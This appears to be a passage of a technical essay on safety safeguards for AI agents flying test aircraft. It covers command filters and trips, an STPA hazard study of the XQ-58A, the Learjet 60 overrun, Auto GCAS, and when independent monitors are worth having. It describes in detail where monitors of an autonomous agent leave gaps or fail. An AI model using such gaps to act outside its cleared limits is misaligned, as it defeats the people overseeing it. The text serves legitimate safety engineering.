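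The last two steps would compare a network trained without the filter with one trained alongside it. Training with the filter keeps the simulated aircraft safe while the network experiments. But a network that never goes below a floor in training may learn to rely on the filter, which would make it less safe when the filter is off.

### Correct the agent or disconnect it?

The argument for correcting the autonomy's commands is that it makes better use of limited test time. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* that the most valuable data lie near a system's limits. A safeguard that modifies commands near those limits lets the test continue instead of ending it with a shutdown.

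Suppose a team has an hour of airspace, and each test point takes two minutes to set up and four to fly. The team can complete ten points and record 40 minutes of autonomous flight. If half the points end in a trip midway and the crew needs two minutes to recover each time, the team completes only five points and records 30 minutes. A filter that prevented every trip would double the completed points.

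Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues do not measure this benefit. In their case study, a neural network pointed a small satellite's sensor at a target while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The network's own commands kept the sensor within that limit, so the results do not test correction, and the researchers leave the analysis of their safety filter to future work. The benefit may be larger in orbit than at Edwards, because a satellite that shuts down its autonomy may have to enter a safe mode and contact the ground, while the X-62A's crew can set up the next run themselves.

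Once a filter changes a command, the aircraft's path no longer shows what the agent alone would have done. An agent could keep trying to descend below the altitude floor for ten minutes, and the recorded altitude could still look safe. The team therefore has to record the agent's original commands alongside the corrected ones, as Singletary and colleagues did with their pilots, and count large or frequent corrections against the agent.

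To correct the autonomy, a safeguard also needs access to the right commands. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues explain that if the autonomy sends only waypoints, a safeguard at that level can switch to a backup or adjust the instructions that go into the controller. It can't directly limit quantities such as speed or turning force. A watchdog that disconnects the autonomy is therefore a natural choice for small drones with a simple waypoint autopilot, while an agent that commands load factor and roll rate is easier to correct.

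| | Command limiter | Barrier-based filter | Safety trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | The command and two bounds | The aircraft's state and a model of how it will respond | A measured value and a limit |
| What happens to the agent | It keeps flying with clipped commands | It keeps flying with corrected commands | It loses control of the aircraft |
| Main weakness | It ignores how commands combine over time | An error in the model or the margin can defeat it | It ends the test point, and someone must recover the aircraft |

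A trip, which disconnects the agent, is much easier to check than a filter like Guardrails, which has to repeatedly predict a whole turn from a simplified model. A trip that fails either leaves the agent in control when it should have disconnected it or disconnects it for no reason, whereas a faulty filter might itself steer the aircraft into danger, for example by applying a correction with the wrong sign while the agent was flying safely.

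This favours the order planned for Have Leash, with the filter acting before the trips. The filter then saves test points when a working agent would slightly exceed a limit, and the trips protect the aircraft if the filter makes a mistake. Disconnecting the agent is still better when it has broken down. If its altitude reading freezes and it keeps commanding a descent towards the floor, a working filter can hold the aircraft above the floor for the rest of the flight, but the team learns nothing more from the test point.

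## What a hazard analysis of the XQ-58A found

Bowers and Thomas found the gaps in the XQ-58A's command limiters by applying STPA after the aircraft had gone through the usual airworthiness and safety assessments, but before its agents first flew. The abstract of their paper, which MIT AeroAstro published, lists three more problems that, like the gaps, were not faults in the neural network: safety limits that the team could not easily change, a confusing handover between pilot and agent, and risks in the manoeuvre that returns the aircraft to human control.

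The XQ-58A is about 30 feet (9 metres) long and can exceed nine-tenths of the speed of sound, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *AI Algorithms Fly Uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie Drone for Three Hour Sortie*. Before the three-hour flight at Eglin on 25 July 2023, the Air Force Research Laboratory had tried the agents' algorithms on ten X-62A sorties, according to a photo caption in AFRL (2023). The test environment included both civil and restricted airspace, and a crewed chase aircraft flew nearby, so a runaway agent could endanger people even though nobody was aboard the XQ-58A.

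The system's design was already fixed when the study took place, so the analysts could find weaknesses more easily than they could remove them.

### How the study worked

The study took 11 days in three sessions, with four days on the aircraft alone, five on the aircraft with the AI added, and two on the same combination with more detail about the AI. Training in the method took up part of the first two sessions. Bowers and Thomas concentrated on how the test would run and largely left aside the systems' internal design. They treated the AI agent as a black box that might do anything, and judged the protections around it, the Autonomy Safety Sandbox, on that assumption.

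With that assumption, analysts don't have to explain the network or estimate how often it errs. Their conclusions also still hold after the agent is retrained, provided the new version sends the same kinds of command through the same connections.

STPA has four steps. McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, explain them for flight testers, using a remotely piloted model of an Airbus A320 at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR):

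1. List the losses to prevent, such as an injury or a destroyed aircraft, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as flying too close to another aircraft.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands what, and what information comes back.
3. Take each command in turn and look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out why each unsafe command might occur.

The third step of STPA is to consider four ways a command could go wrong. One such command on the XQ-58A lets the host flight computer disable the agent. The examples are illustrative.

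| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The aircraft leaves the cleared envelope and the agent stays in control |
| It does harm when given | The agent is cut off while a chase aircraft is in the path of the recovery |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The aircraft is already too low to pull out |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The command lapses during the recovery and the agent takes control again |

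An analyst can turn each row into a requirement using the templates in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020). For example, the late command becomes a requirement that the flight computer disable the agent within a stated time of the aircraft reaching a limit.

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for causes. The flight computer might leave the agent in control because the altimeter is wrong or the trip has failed, and a conventional failure analysis should catch both. But the trip could also be working correctly with its limit set far below the floor of the cleared envelope. A conventional analysis would miss that cause because no part has failed.

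Bowers and Thomas's slides teach this kind of reasoning with an example based on the X-47B, a Navy drone that could land itself on an aircraft carrier. In the example, the drone aborts a landing even though it has too little fuel to try again. Its software has no measurement of the crosswind at the landing site, so it uses sideslip higher up as a substitute. The sideslip is too large, and the software's rule is to abort at once. The remote operator could force the landing but doesn't, because the crosswind reported from the ground is acceptable and the operator expects the drone to land. The drone may run out of fuel even though the software follows its rule and the operator acts sensibly on the information available.

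### Commands that are safe only one at a time

The XQ-58A's limiters check load factor, roll rate and throttle separately, so they would have allowed the inverted 4 g pull and the growing oscillation. They would also have allowed some dangerous uses of the throttle.

Suppose an agent holds a level 3 g turn at 200 metres per second and closes the throttle. If drag is an eighth of lift and the engine gives almost no thrust, the aircraft slows by about 3.7 metres per second every second. An aircraft that stalls at 80 metres per second in straight flight stalls at about 139 in a 3 g turn, because the wing has to produce three times the lift. This aircraft would slow to that speed in about 17 seconds. A speed trip set at 100 metres per second, which leaves a reasonable margin in straight flight, would act too late to prevent the stall. These figures are invented, but any winged aircraft stalls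 at a higher speed when its wing has to produce more lift.

The limiters missed such cases because of their simple logic. Bowers and Thomas's diagram for this finding shows airspeed, altitude, load factor and roll among the feedback, so the information needed for a better check seems to have been available. One better check would tie the permitted load factor to speed:

$$N_z \le \left(\frac{V}{V_s}\right)^2,$$

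where $V_s$ is the stall speed in straight and level flight. At 120 metres per second, the aircraft in the example could then pull at most 2.25 g, and engineers would set the limit somewhat lower to leave a margin. This rule would prevent the stall in the turn but not the inverted pull, which happens at a normal speed. Covering that as well would take something closer to Guardrails.

Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres and, according to the abstract, the team created new mitigations after learning of the gap. Neither the slides nor the abstract describes these mitigations. If the team put an extra check in the agent's software, it would be only a backup.

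### Safety limits in the wrong place

The aircraft's auto-disable worked independently of the agent, but its altitude and airspeed limits were hard for the test team to change. The cleared envelope for a test depends on that day's airspace, the planned manoeuvres and how much the team already trusts the setup. Fixed limits will often be too loose for a cautious early flight.

Suppose the aircraft's fixed altitude trip acts at 1,500 metres and the team has cleared a test down to 3,000. An agent descending at 100 metres per second would spend 15 seconds below the cleared altitude before the aircraft reacted. During that time, only the agent's own trip or a person could stop the descent.

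Fixed limits are also hard to test in flight. To check the trip in this example, the team would have to fly 1,500 metres below the cleared floor. With an adjustable limit, it could raise the trip to 4,000 metres for one run and descend gently through it. If the trip failed, the pilot would still have 1,000 metres above the cleared floor in which to take over. Singletary and colleagues describe pilots deliberately pushing against Guardrails' limits on the X-62A, which they could do because those limits were set high above the ground.

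Bowers and Thomas recommended flexible limits and said testers should take part in the design early. Flexible limits add the risk that someone loads the wrong number, so the team would need to check the value before each flight. EIN Presswire describes the X-62A's HAVE HOLIDAYS tests of user-set limits, which suggest that other testers wanted the same flexibility.

According to the abstract, the team needed a new mechanism to enforce the XQ-58A's cleared envelope. The published descriptions don't establish where it ran. If it ran on the host flight computer, the aircraft enforced the cleared envelope. If it was one of the agent's "redundant" trips, which the slides also list, the autonomy provided the only automatic protection between the cleared envelope and the aircraft's fixed limits, and the team would have had to rely on people to stop the agent in that range.

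### Confusion over who was flying

The remote pilot had no direct indication of the agent's status or actions. The pilot's display showed whether autonomy mode was on, but that did not always mean the agent was in control. To start a test point, the remote pilot enabled autonomy mode, the agent requested control, and the flight computer accepted the request. Until the computer accepted, the display showed that autonomy mode was on even though the agent was not yet flying the aircraft.

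A pilot who wrongly thinks the agent is flying may leave the controls alone while the aircraft drifts towards a limit. One who wrongly thinks the agent has disengaged may start flying while it is still sending commands. A pilot on board might feel the jet respond to the agent's inputs, but a pilot on the ground has only the displays and the radio.

The abstract calls the scenarios that could follow "potentially catastrophic". Some of the missing information may have already been available, since the control diagram includes a yes-or-no signal for whether the autonomy is in control. The signal appears to go to the autonomy operator, who would have to pass it on by voice. That works in a calm moment, but in an emergency the message may come late or get lost among other calls.

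Bowers and Thomas recommended giving the remote pilot an unambiguous indication of the agent's status. To be unambiguous, the signal should come from the part of the flight computer that selects whose commands to use, because a light driven by the agent's own report could stay on after the computer had stopped using the agent's commands.

The Dutch model had nearly the same flaw, although it used no neural network. McCafferty and Bumgardner found that an indicator on its ground displays showed whether the automatic guidance system was healthy enough to take control, but not whether it had done so. If the guidance failed and the aircraft reverted to assisted manual control, the operator might not realise that they had to fly it. Their remedies included a tone when the control mode changed and a second person to watch the mode. They also told the operator to expect, when switching modes, that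 the automation would not take over. An operator who expects this keeps flying until there is evidence that the automation has control, which is safer than wrongly assuming that it does.

### The manoeuvre that hands the aircraft back

When the XQ-58A's agent loses control, a scripted manoeuvre levels the aircraft and gives it to the remote pilot. The manoeuvre runs on the aircraft's side, so a misbehaving agent should not be able to interfere with it. Yet according to the abstract, the manoeuvre introduced "new unforeseen risks". The abstract doesn't identify them, but the control diagram suggests some possibilities.

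The manoeuvre's inputs are airspeed, altitude, load factor, roll and pitch. Nothing on that list gives the position of another aircraft. Suppose a chase aircraft is 150 metres away at the same height, on the outside of a turn at 60 degrees of bank. If the XQ-58A levels its wings and flies straight while the chase pilot keeps turning, their paths converge with a sideways acceleration of about 17 metres per second squared. The gap closes in

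$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2\times150}{17}} \approx 4.2 \text{ seconds},$$

plus the short time the drone needs to roll level. The chase pilot has to notice and turn away within that time. A trip that disconnects the agent for a harmless reason could set off this sequence.

The target speed may also be wrong. The manoeuvre holds the aircraft's current speed, so the remote pilot may take over an aircraft that the agent has let slow almost to a stall. Zero pitch doesn't guarantee level flight either, because a wing normally needs a small positive angle to the air to support the aircraft. If that angle is 5 degrees and the manoeuvre holds the nose on the horizon, the aircraft descends at 5 degrees. At 200 metres per second, it loses about 17 metres of height every second unless the script also corrects for altitude.

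A team could reduce these risks by briefing the chase pilot to stay where a sudden return to straight flight would be harmless, by having the manoeuvre restore a safe speed, or by letting the remote pilot interrupt the script. Each option makes the recovery depend on more information or on another person, so the team would have to analyse the changed recovery too.

### Why procedures were a poor substitute

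Bowers and Thomas concluded that the aircraft's safety mechanisms "would not prevent all likely concerns". Their method allowed for any behavior by the agent, however improbable, but this conclusion was about likely problems. The team had to cover some of the gaps with procedures, which moved more of the responsibility to the people running the test.

A gap in the aircraft's safeguards is no reason to rely on the agent, so testers still trust the aircraft's limits more than the agent's own. But they have to check that the safeguards cover each hazard, and the XQ-58A's did not cover all of them.

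The gaps could also combine. An agent might descend out of the cleared envelope while staying above the aircraft's fixed trip limit, so the procedure would require the remote pilot to disable the agent. The pilot might then lose several seconds working out whether the agent was in control. Once the agent was disabled, the aircraft would probably start its scripted manoeuvre with the chase aircraft still nearby. Separate reviews of each safeguard could miss this combination, because each safeguard would pass a test of its intended function.

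The slides call the procedural remedies "heavy handed". A procedure has to allow for human delay, and it applies on every run, including the many on which the agent behaves well. If noticing a descent, calling an abort and sending the command takes six seconds, an aircraft descending at 100 metres per second loses 600 metres in that time. It would lose only 10 metres with an automatic trip that takes a tenth of a second. The procedure must allow for those 600 metres as well as the height needed for recovery. If the available airspace is only 2,000 metres deep, the allowance for delay alone takes up 30% of it.

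Some procedures that work for a human pilot don't work for an agent. A test director can tell a pilot never to fly upside down. Developers can give a black-box agent the same limit in training, but analysts have to assume that it may roll over anyway. The team therefore needs enough spare altitude for a person to notice the roll, disable the agent and recover the aircraft, even if no agent ever flies upside down.

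Many of these changes are small if they are made during design, before anyone has verified the flight software. An engineer can make a limit adjustable, for example, or send the agent's true status to the pilot's display. Once the design is fixed, the same change may require new testing and approval, so the test team adds a procedure instead. Bowers and Thomas called such late repairs "band-aids" and recommended using STPA during design.

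McCafferty and Bumgardner had the same experience. Their aircraft's configuration was mostly settled, so most of their remedies became procedures, although they could still influence the instruments and the operators' displays. Of the XQ-58A's four problems, the pilot's missing indication is probably the easiest to fix late, and the limiters are among the hardest.

### How much weight the study can bear

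The evidence comes from one aircraft. Bowers was the lead test engineer for its flights, and Thomas co-wrote the method's manual, the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). They knew the aircraft well and had little reason to invent flaws in it, which makes their findings about it more credible. Their claim that STPA was effective deserves more caution. Nobody ran a conventional review for comparison, and one with the same people and another 11 days might have found some of the same gaps.

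The study also gives no failure rates. McCafferty and Bumgardner explain that STPA leaves out probabilities on purpose, because numbers can give a false sense of precision and make it easier to dismiss an awkward case. This is a sensible way to search for hazards, but an STPA table doesn't show whether a gap would matter once in a million flights or every day, so a review board still has to judge how likely each hazard is before it rates a test.

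The study also does not compare the agent's trips with the aircraft's in flight. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led the Air Force's AI testing, said in AFRL's announcement that the July sortie "proved out a multi-layer safety framework". The announcement does not report whether any trip activated, how far past the limit the aircraft was if one did, or whether the agent would have stopped itself.

### What the analysis cost

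In the Dutch project, McCafferty and Bumgardner checked 33 commands for four ways each could be unsafe, 132 combinations in all, and identified 73 unsafe control actions. They needed an estimated 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials before they were comfortable with the method. The process took significantly longer than a traditional test hazard analysis, which lists hazards with their causes and effects. They judged it likely to find more risks, but they based this on one project without a measured comparison.

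Bowers and Thomas recommend at least five days for a detailed analysis, preferably in person, with the test team, the operators and people who know each system. If ten people attended for five days, they would spend 50 working days in total. That could be excessive for a small drone over an empty range, but it is easier to justify for a jet that shares the air with crewed aircraft.

Part of the benefit is that it gets those people to compare their assumptions. In the Dutch study, everyone on the team insisted that a roll command did not move the flaps, but the aircraft's documentation indicated that it did. The engineer who programmed the controller then explained that the command was in the code but switched off. The team could have built a hazard analysis on either version without noticing the disagreement.

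STPA can't replace ordinary engineering checks. McCafferty and Bumgardner could use it to identify weak aircraft performance as a hazard, but not to determine whether they had chosen the right batteries. Similarly, an analysis of the XQ-58A can establish that the aircraft needs an automatic altitude limit at a certain height, but the team still has to test whether the software enforces it.

### Later flights at Eglin

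King reports that the first sortie covered standard flying and navigation tasks and the safety guardrails, and that the agents first faced simulated opponents on the second, in August 2023. This order was sensible because the team tried the safeguards before asking the agents to fly more aggressively. King doesn't say which fixes from the hazard analysis were aboard.

By July 2025 the human's job had changed. *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges, 2025) describes an exercise at Eglin in which the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58As from their own cockpits. Hodges calls the drones semi-autonomous but does not describe their safeguards. The finding about unclear control matters more here, because a pilot flying a fighter has less attention to spare for working out who is flying two other aircraft.

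Bowers's squadron, the 40th Flight Test Squadron, has since moved to ordinary F-16s fitted with an autonomy kit, under a programme called VENOM. In 2025 it planned F-16 simulator tests to confirm that the autonomy could not exceed the flight envelope, whatever it commanded (King, in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*). This resembles the black-box question from the XQ-58A study. A simulator also lets engineers push an aircraft's limits without endangering anyone, though it can't fully replace checks in flight. The squadron also wanted to keep aggressive manoeuvres within what the pilot's body could tolerate, a limit that the uncrewed XQ-58A did not need.

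The modified F-16s began flying in June 2026, and an agent controlled one in the air in July (King, 2026, *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*). The kit connects to the flight controls without changing the F-16's core software, and the pilot aboard can switch between human and AI control (Taylor, 2026, *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA*). Leaving that software alone preserves the value of the F-16's long record with human pilots, but the kit or the pilot must then provide any limit that an agent needs and the F-16 lacks. The announcements of these flights do not mention STPA, so it is unclear how far the lessons from the XQ-58A shaped the design.

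## How the aircraft's own safety logic can fail

The F-16's long record is good evidence about its safety logic only for situations like those in the record. Such logic can work for years and then do harm when a sensor breaks or a case comes up that its designers left out. Testers who rank the aircraft's safeguards above the autonomy's need to know how the aircraft's safeguards can fail and whether any of those failures justifies changing the ranking.

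### The Learjet that sped up when its crew tried to stop

On 19 September 2008, a Learjet 60 business jet ran off the end of a runway in Columbia, South Carolina, killing both pilots and two of the four passengers. The official account is *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2010), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

The jet had thrust reversers, doors behind each engine that redirect the exhaust forwards to help slow the aircraft. Doors that opened in flight could make the aircraft hard to control, so Learjet's logic let them stay open only while switches on the landing gear showed that the wheels were carrying the aircraft's weight. The doors closed if almost any of the logic's conditions failed, which Learjet's engineers regarded as fail-safe.

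The accident unfolded in about half a minute:

1. Badly underinflated tyres began to burst at about 137 knots, just after the jet had passed the speed beyond which crews are trained to continue a takeoff.
2. The captain decided to stop anyway. The reversers opened and the jet slowed.
3. Pieces of tyre damaged sensors or wiring on the landing gear, and the logic began to treat the jet as airborne.
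4. The reversers closed, but the levers in the cockpit stayed at full reverse.
5. The engine computers changed to their settings for forward thrust and interpreted the lever position as a request for nearly full takeoff power.

The fifth step was possible because the forward and reverse levers shared the same position sensors. The crew had no warning light to show what had happened. They had to stow the reverser levers to cut the power, which a pilot trying to stop would be very unlikely to think of. About seven seconds passed before the first officer called for a shutdown. A jet at 123 knots covers about 440 metres in that time, and this one had about 760 metres of runway left when the forward thrust began.

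Thomas (2019), in *STPA intro*, uses the crash to teach hazard analysis because the control system "operated exactly as designed". He simplifies the events in his slides, writing that the computer ignored the pilots' commands. In the NTSB's reconstruction, the computer carried out the commands at first and then reversed their effect.

The NTSB names the neglected tyres and the late decision to stop as the probable cause of the accident, and the reverser design as a contributing factor. Investigators could not establish whether the jet would have stopped in time without the forward thrust, but if it had still left the runway, it would have been moving more slowly.

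### What would have helped the Learjet

Learjet had already tried to fix the problem. In 2001 another Learjet 60 hit deer on landing, which damaged a gear switch, and its reversers ended up closed. The company then added the wheel-speed sensors as a second way to detect that the aircraft was on the ground, and the jet that crashed in 2008 had this modification. But the wiring for both kinds of sensor ran along the same landing-gear struts, where one burst tyre could damage both. The backup was also designed for landings and became available only after the switches had indicated flight for at least two minutes, so it may not have been active during a takeoff in which the aircraft never left the ground.

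A better response to the false signal would have helped even without better sensors. If the reversers close unexpectedly on the Learjet 45, which has electronic reversers, the aircraft moves the levers to the stowed position and reduces the engines to idle. With the same damage, that aircraft would have lost reverse thrust but would not have accelerated. Losing reverse thrust is fairly minor, since the wheel brakes do most of the stopping and operators may fly a Learjet 60 for up to ten days with its reversers out of use.

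Designers of a safety trip can apply the same test by asking what the trip's action would do if the reading that triggered it were false. The action should be tolerable whether or not the reading is true. Handing control of the X-62A to a pilot who is ready to fly it usually passes this test. The XQ-58A's scripted return to level flight passes only if no chase aircraft is in the way.

A plausibility check might also have caught the false signal. The jet was slowing down with its reversers open, below the speed at which the crew would have raised the nose, so it was very unlikely to have just taken off. Such a check would have to be written carefully, because a bad one could keep the reversers open in flight.

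A person can sometimes provide evidence that the aircraft's sensors don't. In their analysis of the Have Leash formation flight, Hobbs and colleagues treat the view from the cockpit as a separate source of truth and require the safety pilot to compare it with the instruments. The XQ-58A's remote pilot has no cockpit view and would have to rely on the chase pilot's radio calls.

After the Learjet accident, the safety board's *Aircraft Accident Report* recommended a new safety assessment of every Learjet system, beyond the reversers, that relied on the air-ground signal. A flight-test team could do the same with its own aircraft by listing every trip that uses a given altimeter or airspeed sensor and working out what each trip would do if that sensor failed.

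### Collisions inside every limit

The aircraft's safety logic can fail even when its readings are accurate, if none of them measures the hazard. For example, two aircraft might fly side by side at 200 metres per second, 150 metres apart and at the same height. If one turns three degrees towards the other and levels its wings, the gap closes at about 10 metres per second and they collide in 14 seconds. No trip on speed, altitude, load factor or attitude would act in that time.

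Hobbs and colleagues had to plan for this in Have Leash. They identified four hazards that could hurt someone or damage an aircraft. The table shows the plan's main protection against each.

| Hazard | Main protection in the plan |
|---|---|
| Flying too close to another aircraft or the ground | Added safety filter for the lead aircraft; a minimum altitude for the ground |
| Loss of control | Safety trips |
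| Leaving the permitted airspace | Added safety filter |
| A manoeuvre violent enough to harm the pilot or the structure | Safety trips |

The old trips cover two of the four. The filter, which corrects the network's commands, covers most of the rest, but it needs information that the trips do not. To maintain distance from the lead aircraft, it needs that aircraft's position, which it gets from radio reports.

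A frozen report can make the filter react to a false danger or miss a real one. If the wingman is 150 metres behind the leader at 200 metres per second when the reports freeze, the filter's record shows the leader stopped in mid-air. The filter may make the wingman swerve to avoid empty sky. Three-quarters of a second later the wingman passes the leader's recorded position, and from then on the recorded distance grows, even if the wingman is closing on the real leader.

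The analysis traces many such faults and derives a requirement from each:

| What could go wrong | What the analysts require |
|---|---|
| A position report is false | The filter compares it with recent history and the aircraft's limits, and alerts the pilot if it is implausible |
| The network stops sending commands | The filter works from the last command, or continues the current manoeuvre if there was none |
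| An operator enters the wrong boundary or separation distance | The display makes the units clear, and software checks the values |
| The filter and the next component use different units | Both follow one agreed format |
| The calculation takes too long | The filter must finish within part of each control cycle |
| No safe command exists | The filter alerts the pilot |
| Someone switches the filter back on when the aircraft is already too close | The display warns them first |

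The mistake over units could make the safeguard itself dangerous. If the filter told the wingman to slow to 500 feet per second, which is 296 knots, and the next component treated the number as knots, the wingman would accelerate towards the leader.

These requirements are for a hypothetical test, and Hobbs and colleagues describe them as early work. They leave the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms to be set at the design stage. The list still shows how much can go wrong in a safeguard that is independent of the network. That independence protects the safeguard from the network's mistakes, but a bad radio link or a mistyped distance can still make it fail.

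The filter's separation rule also covers only the lead aircraft. Under the plan, a photo chase aircraft stays at a safe distance, and the safety pilot takes control if any other traffic comes close. Removing the other aircraft is a simpler protection, so Have Leash would begin with a simulated leader. If the wingman flew through it, the test would still produce useful data and nobody would be hurt. The team would add a real leader only after seeing how the filter and the network behaved.

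### False trips

The same analysis lists failure to fly the planned test as a hazard in its own right, and a safeguard that acts without need can cause it. The X-62A's monitor checks more than 200 limits. If 200 independent limits each tripped falsely once in 10,000 test points, the chance of an interruption on any one test point would be

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{200}\approx 0.0198,$$

or about 2 per cent. Over 100 test points, the team could expect two false trips. To reduce the overall rate to one in 1,000, each limit could trip falsely no more than about once in 200,000 test points.

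The rates in this calculation are invented, and real limits are not independent. A noisy airspeed sensor could trip several at once, so the same individual rates would interrupt fewer test points than calculated. But each added limit can still interrupt more test points, so a team can't add limits freely, even if each one seems reliable.

Loosening the limits would reduce false trips but make the aircraft less safe. Voting between sensors is often better. If each of three sensors independently gives a false alarm once in 10,000 test points, and the trip acts only when two agree, the false-alarm rate falls to about $3\times(0.0001)^2$, or one in 33 million. The trip also still works if one of the three fails to detect a real danger. Voting loses much of this benefit when one event affects several sensors, as the burst tyre did.

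It also does little for an agent that flies right beside a limit, where a small gust or slight noise can push a correct reading past that limit. For that case, Hobbs and colleagues recommend training the network to stay inside the limits even when its data are noisy.

### Why fighters put collision avoidance last

The automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, takes control from a trained pilot, so its designers had to take interference especially seriously. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) list the system's aims in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions.

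The collision avoidance system puts preventing collisions last among its priorities because it is on during every flight, and very few flights are about to crash. If one flight in 100,000 would otherwise crash, and the system made a false recovery on one in 1,000, there would be 100 false recoveries for every real one. Each would roll the jet level and pull 5 g, possibly next to another aircraft or in the middle of a fight.

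Pilots can also switch the system off. Hobbs and Li report that frequent false alarms lead people to do this, and one pilot in a study of trust in Auto GCAS thought a single mistake would be enough. A version that caught 99 per cent of impending crashes but was switched off on 30 per cent of flights would prevent about 69 per cent of them, fewer than a version that caught 90 per cent and stayed on.

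Auto GCAS follows its priorities by acting only after a pilot would normally have pulled up, so it rarely interrupts a deliberate low pass. Hardware and software also check its manoeuvre requests before the aircraft carries them out, because a faulty request could endanger a healthy jet. The order of priorities implies that the system should leave the pilot in control when it can't confirm that a recovery is safe.

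The record supports this approach. The system entered service on F-16s in 2014 and had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft by 2023, according to Hobbs and Li. A full assessment would also need to count false recoveries and any harm they caused.

"Do no harm" comes first in Auto GCAS and belongs first in a flight test too. Hobbs and colleagues based their hazard of violent manoeuvres on it. But "do not interfere" deserves less weight when the pilot is an unproven agent. A false trip then usually wastes a few minutes of range time, and there is no good reason to wait until the last moment in case the agent corrects itself.

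### When the monitor becomes as complex as the agent

A team might try to fix the gaps and the false trips with a more sophisticated monitor that could assess whether a manoeuvre was dangerous in its context. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* why this can defeat the monitor's purpose.

A common design pairs a complex function with a simple monitor. Civil standards grade the rigour of development from level A, the strictest, to level E. Engineers can build the monitor to level A and the function to level C, because the monitor will catch the function's dangerous errors. This saves effort only if the monitor is much easier to assure than the function.

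With a neural network as the complex function, checking that each output is within a range may not be enough to tell whether the output is safe. The engineers then have several options, each with a difficulty:

- The monitor can check outputs against a definition of "safe", but the right definition may depend on the situation that the network was responding to.
- It can use separate sensors to detect conditions in which the network performs badly, such as poor light, but only if the engineers know what those conditions are.
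- It can look for inputs unlike those in the network's training, but many monitors of this kind are themselves machine-learned.

In general, the monitor must make decisions under uncertainty, and Fenn and colleagues conclude that assuring it may be at least as hard as assuring the function it monitors. If so, the team would have two systems it could not fully check.

Hobbs and colleagues note, for example, that private aircraft may be in parts of the Edwards airspace without any radio contact with the test. A separation monitor needs only a distance formula for an aircraft that reports its position. It must first find an aircraft that reports nothing, perhaps in camera images, and the natural tool for that is another neural network.

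The argument has much less force when engineers can specify the monitor's decision exactly. Fenn and colleagues suggest that it might then be possible to verify the decision logic mathematically, even if an AI carries it out. The limits that flight testers use differ a good deal in this respect:

| Limit | Can engineers specify it exactly? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor, speed or altitude | Yes, as a measured value and a number | The sensor or the number is wrong |
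| Edge of the test range | Yes, as coordinates | The position or the coordinates are wrong |
| Distance from an aircraft that reports its position | Yes, as a distance | The report is late or false |
| Distance from an aircraft that does not | Only after something has detected it | Nothing detects it |
| Staying out of another aircraft's jet wash | Only roughly | The wash is not where the rule puts it |

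Jet wash is the turbulent air behind an aircraft. The Have Leash plan defines it as everything within 50 feet (15 metres) of the leader's path over the past 60 seconds. A computer can check this rule easily, but the plan calls it an oversimplification. In a crosswind of 5 metres per second, air that the leader disturbed 30 seconds ago has moved 150 metres, ten times the width of the margin. The wingman could therefore fly into the wash even if an engineer had proved that the monitor follows the rule perfectly. The plan leaves this hazard to the safety pilot.

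Fenn and colleagues also warn against a shortcut that could remove the monitor's independence. Software around a neural network often cleans up the sensor data before the network uses them. If the monitor used the same cleaned data, it would depend on code that the engineers had checked less strictly. The monitor should get its data before that software processes them, or the team should hold the software to the monitor's standard.

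The sensible response to the argument for flight testers is to keep the aircraft's limits simple and handle the remaining hazards by other means, such as empty airspace, simulated traffic or a pilot who can see the other aircraft. This becomes harder as tests grow more realistic, because an agent in a crowded exercise can cause an accident in many ways while staying within every limit, while one flying alone over a desert range can do little harm that exact limits wouldn't prevent.

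### When an independent safeguard is worth having

The Learjet accident shows that a protection is not safe just because the aircraft enforces it. The aircraft's logic was independent of the pilots' judgement, and the crew would have been better off if it had not overridden their command. The Have Leash analysis shows that a safeguard can also be unsafe when it works correctly but measures the wrong things.

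Neither case is a reason to rely on the agent instead. An agent that accepted the false air-ground signal would have made the same mistake. Fenn and colleagues add that a machine-learned function may be less able than ordinary software to diagnose its own errors. The agent may have data on other aircraft that the trips lack, but a separate monitor could use the same data.

Whether an independent safeguard is worth having depends on how its own mistakes compare with those it prevents. Let $e$ be the chance that the agent makes a dangerous error on a test point, $m$ the share of those errors that the safeguard misses, and $h$ the chance that the safeguard itself creates a danger. The safeguard reduces the risk if

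$$em+h<e.$$

At the 2 per cent rate of false trips, if one false trip in 1,000 is dangerous, $h$ is about 0.00002. This example also assumes that the safeguard misses one error in 1,000.

| Agent's dangerous errors | Risk per test point without the safeguard | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 test points | 0.01 | 0.00003 |
| 1 in 100,000 test points | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |

The safeguard makes the test more than 300 times safer with the poor agent, although its false trips account for two-thirds of the remaining risk. With the very good agent, it doubles the risk. This is also why Auto GCAS, which supervises skilled pilots, needs such a high threshold for intervening.

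The balance changes when the agent's error rate falls to about one in 50,000. A team would need about 150,000 test points without a dangerous error, all flown by the same version of the agent, to show an error rate that low with 95 per cent confidence. Lockheed Martin counted more than 100 test points in all of Have Remy, shared among at least five agents.
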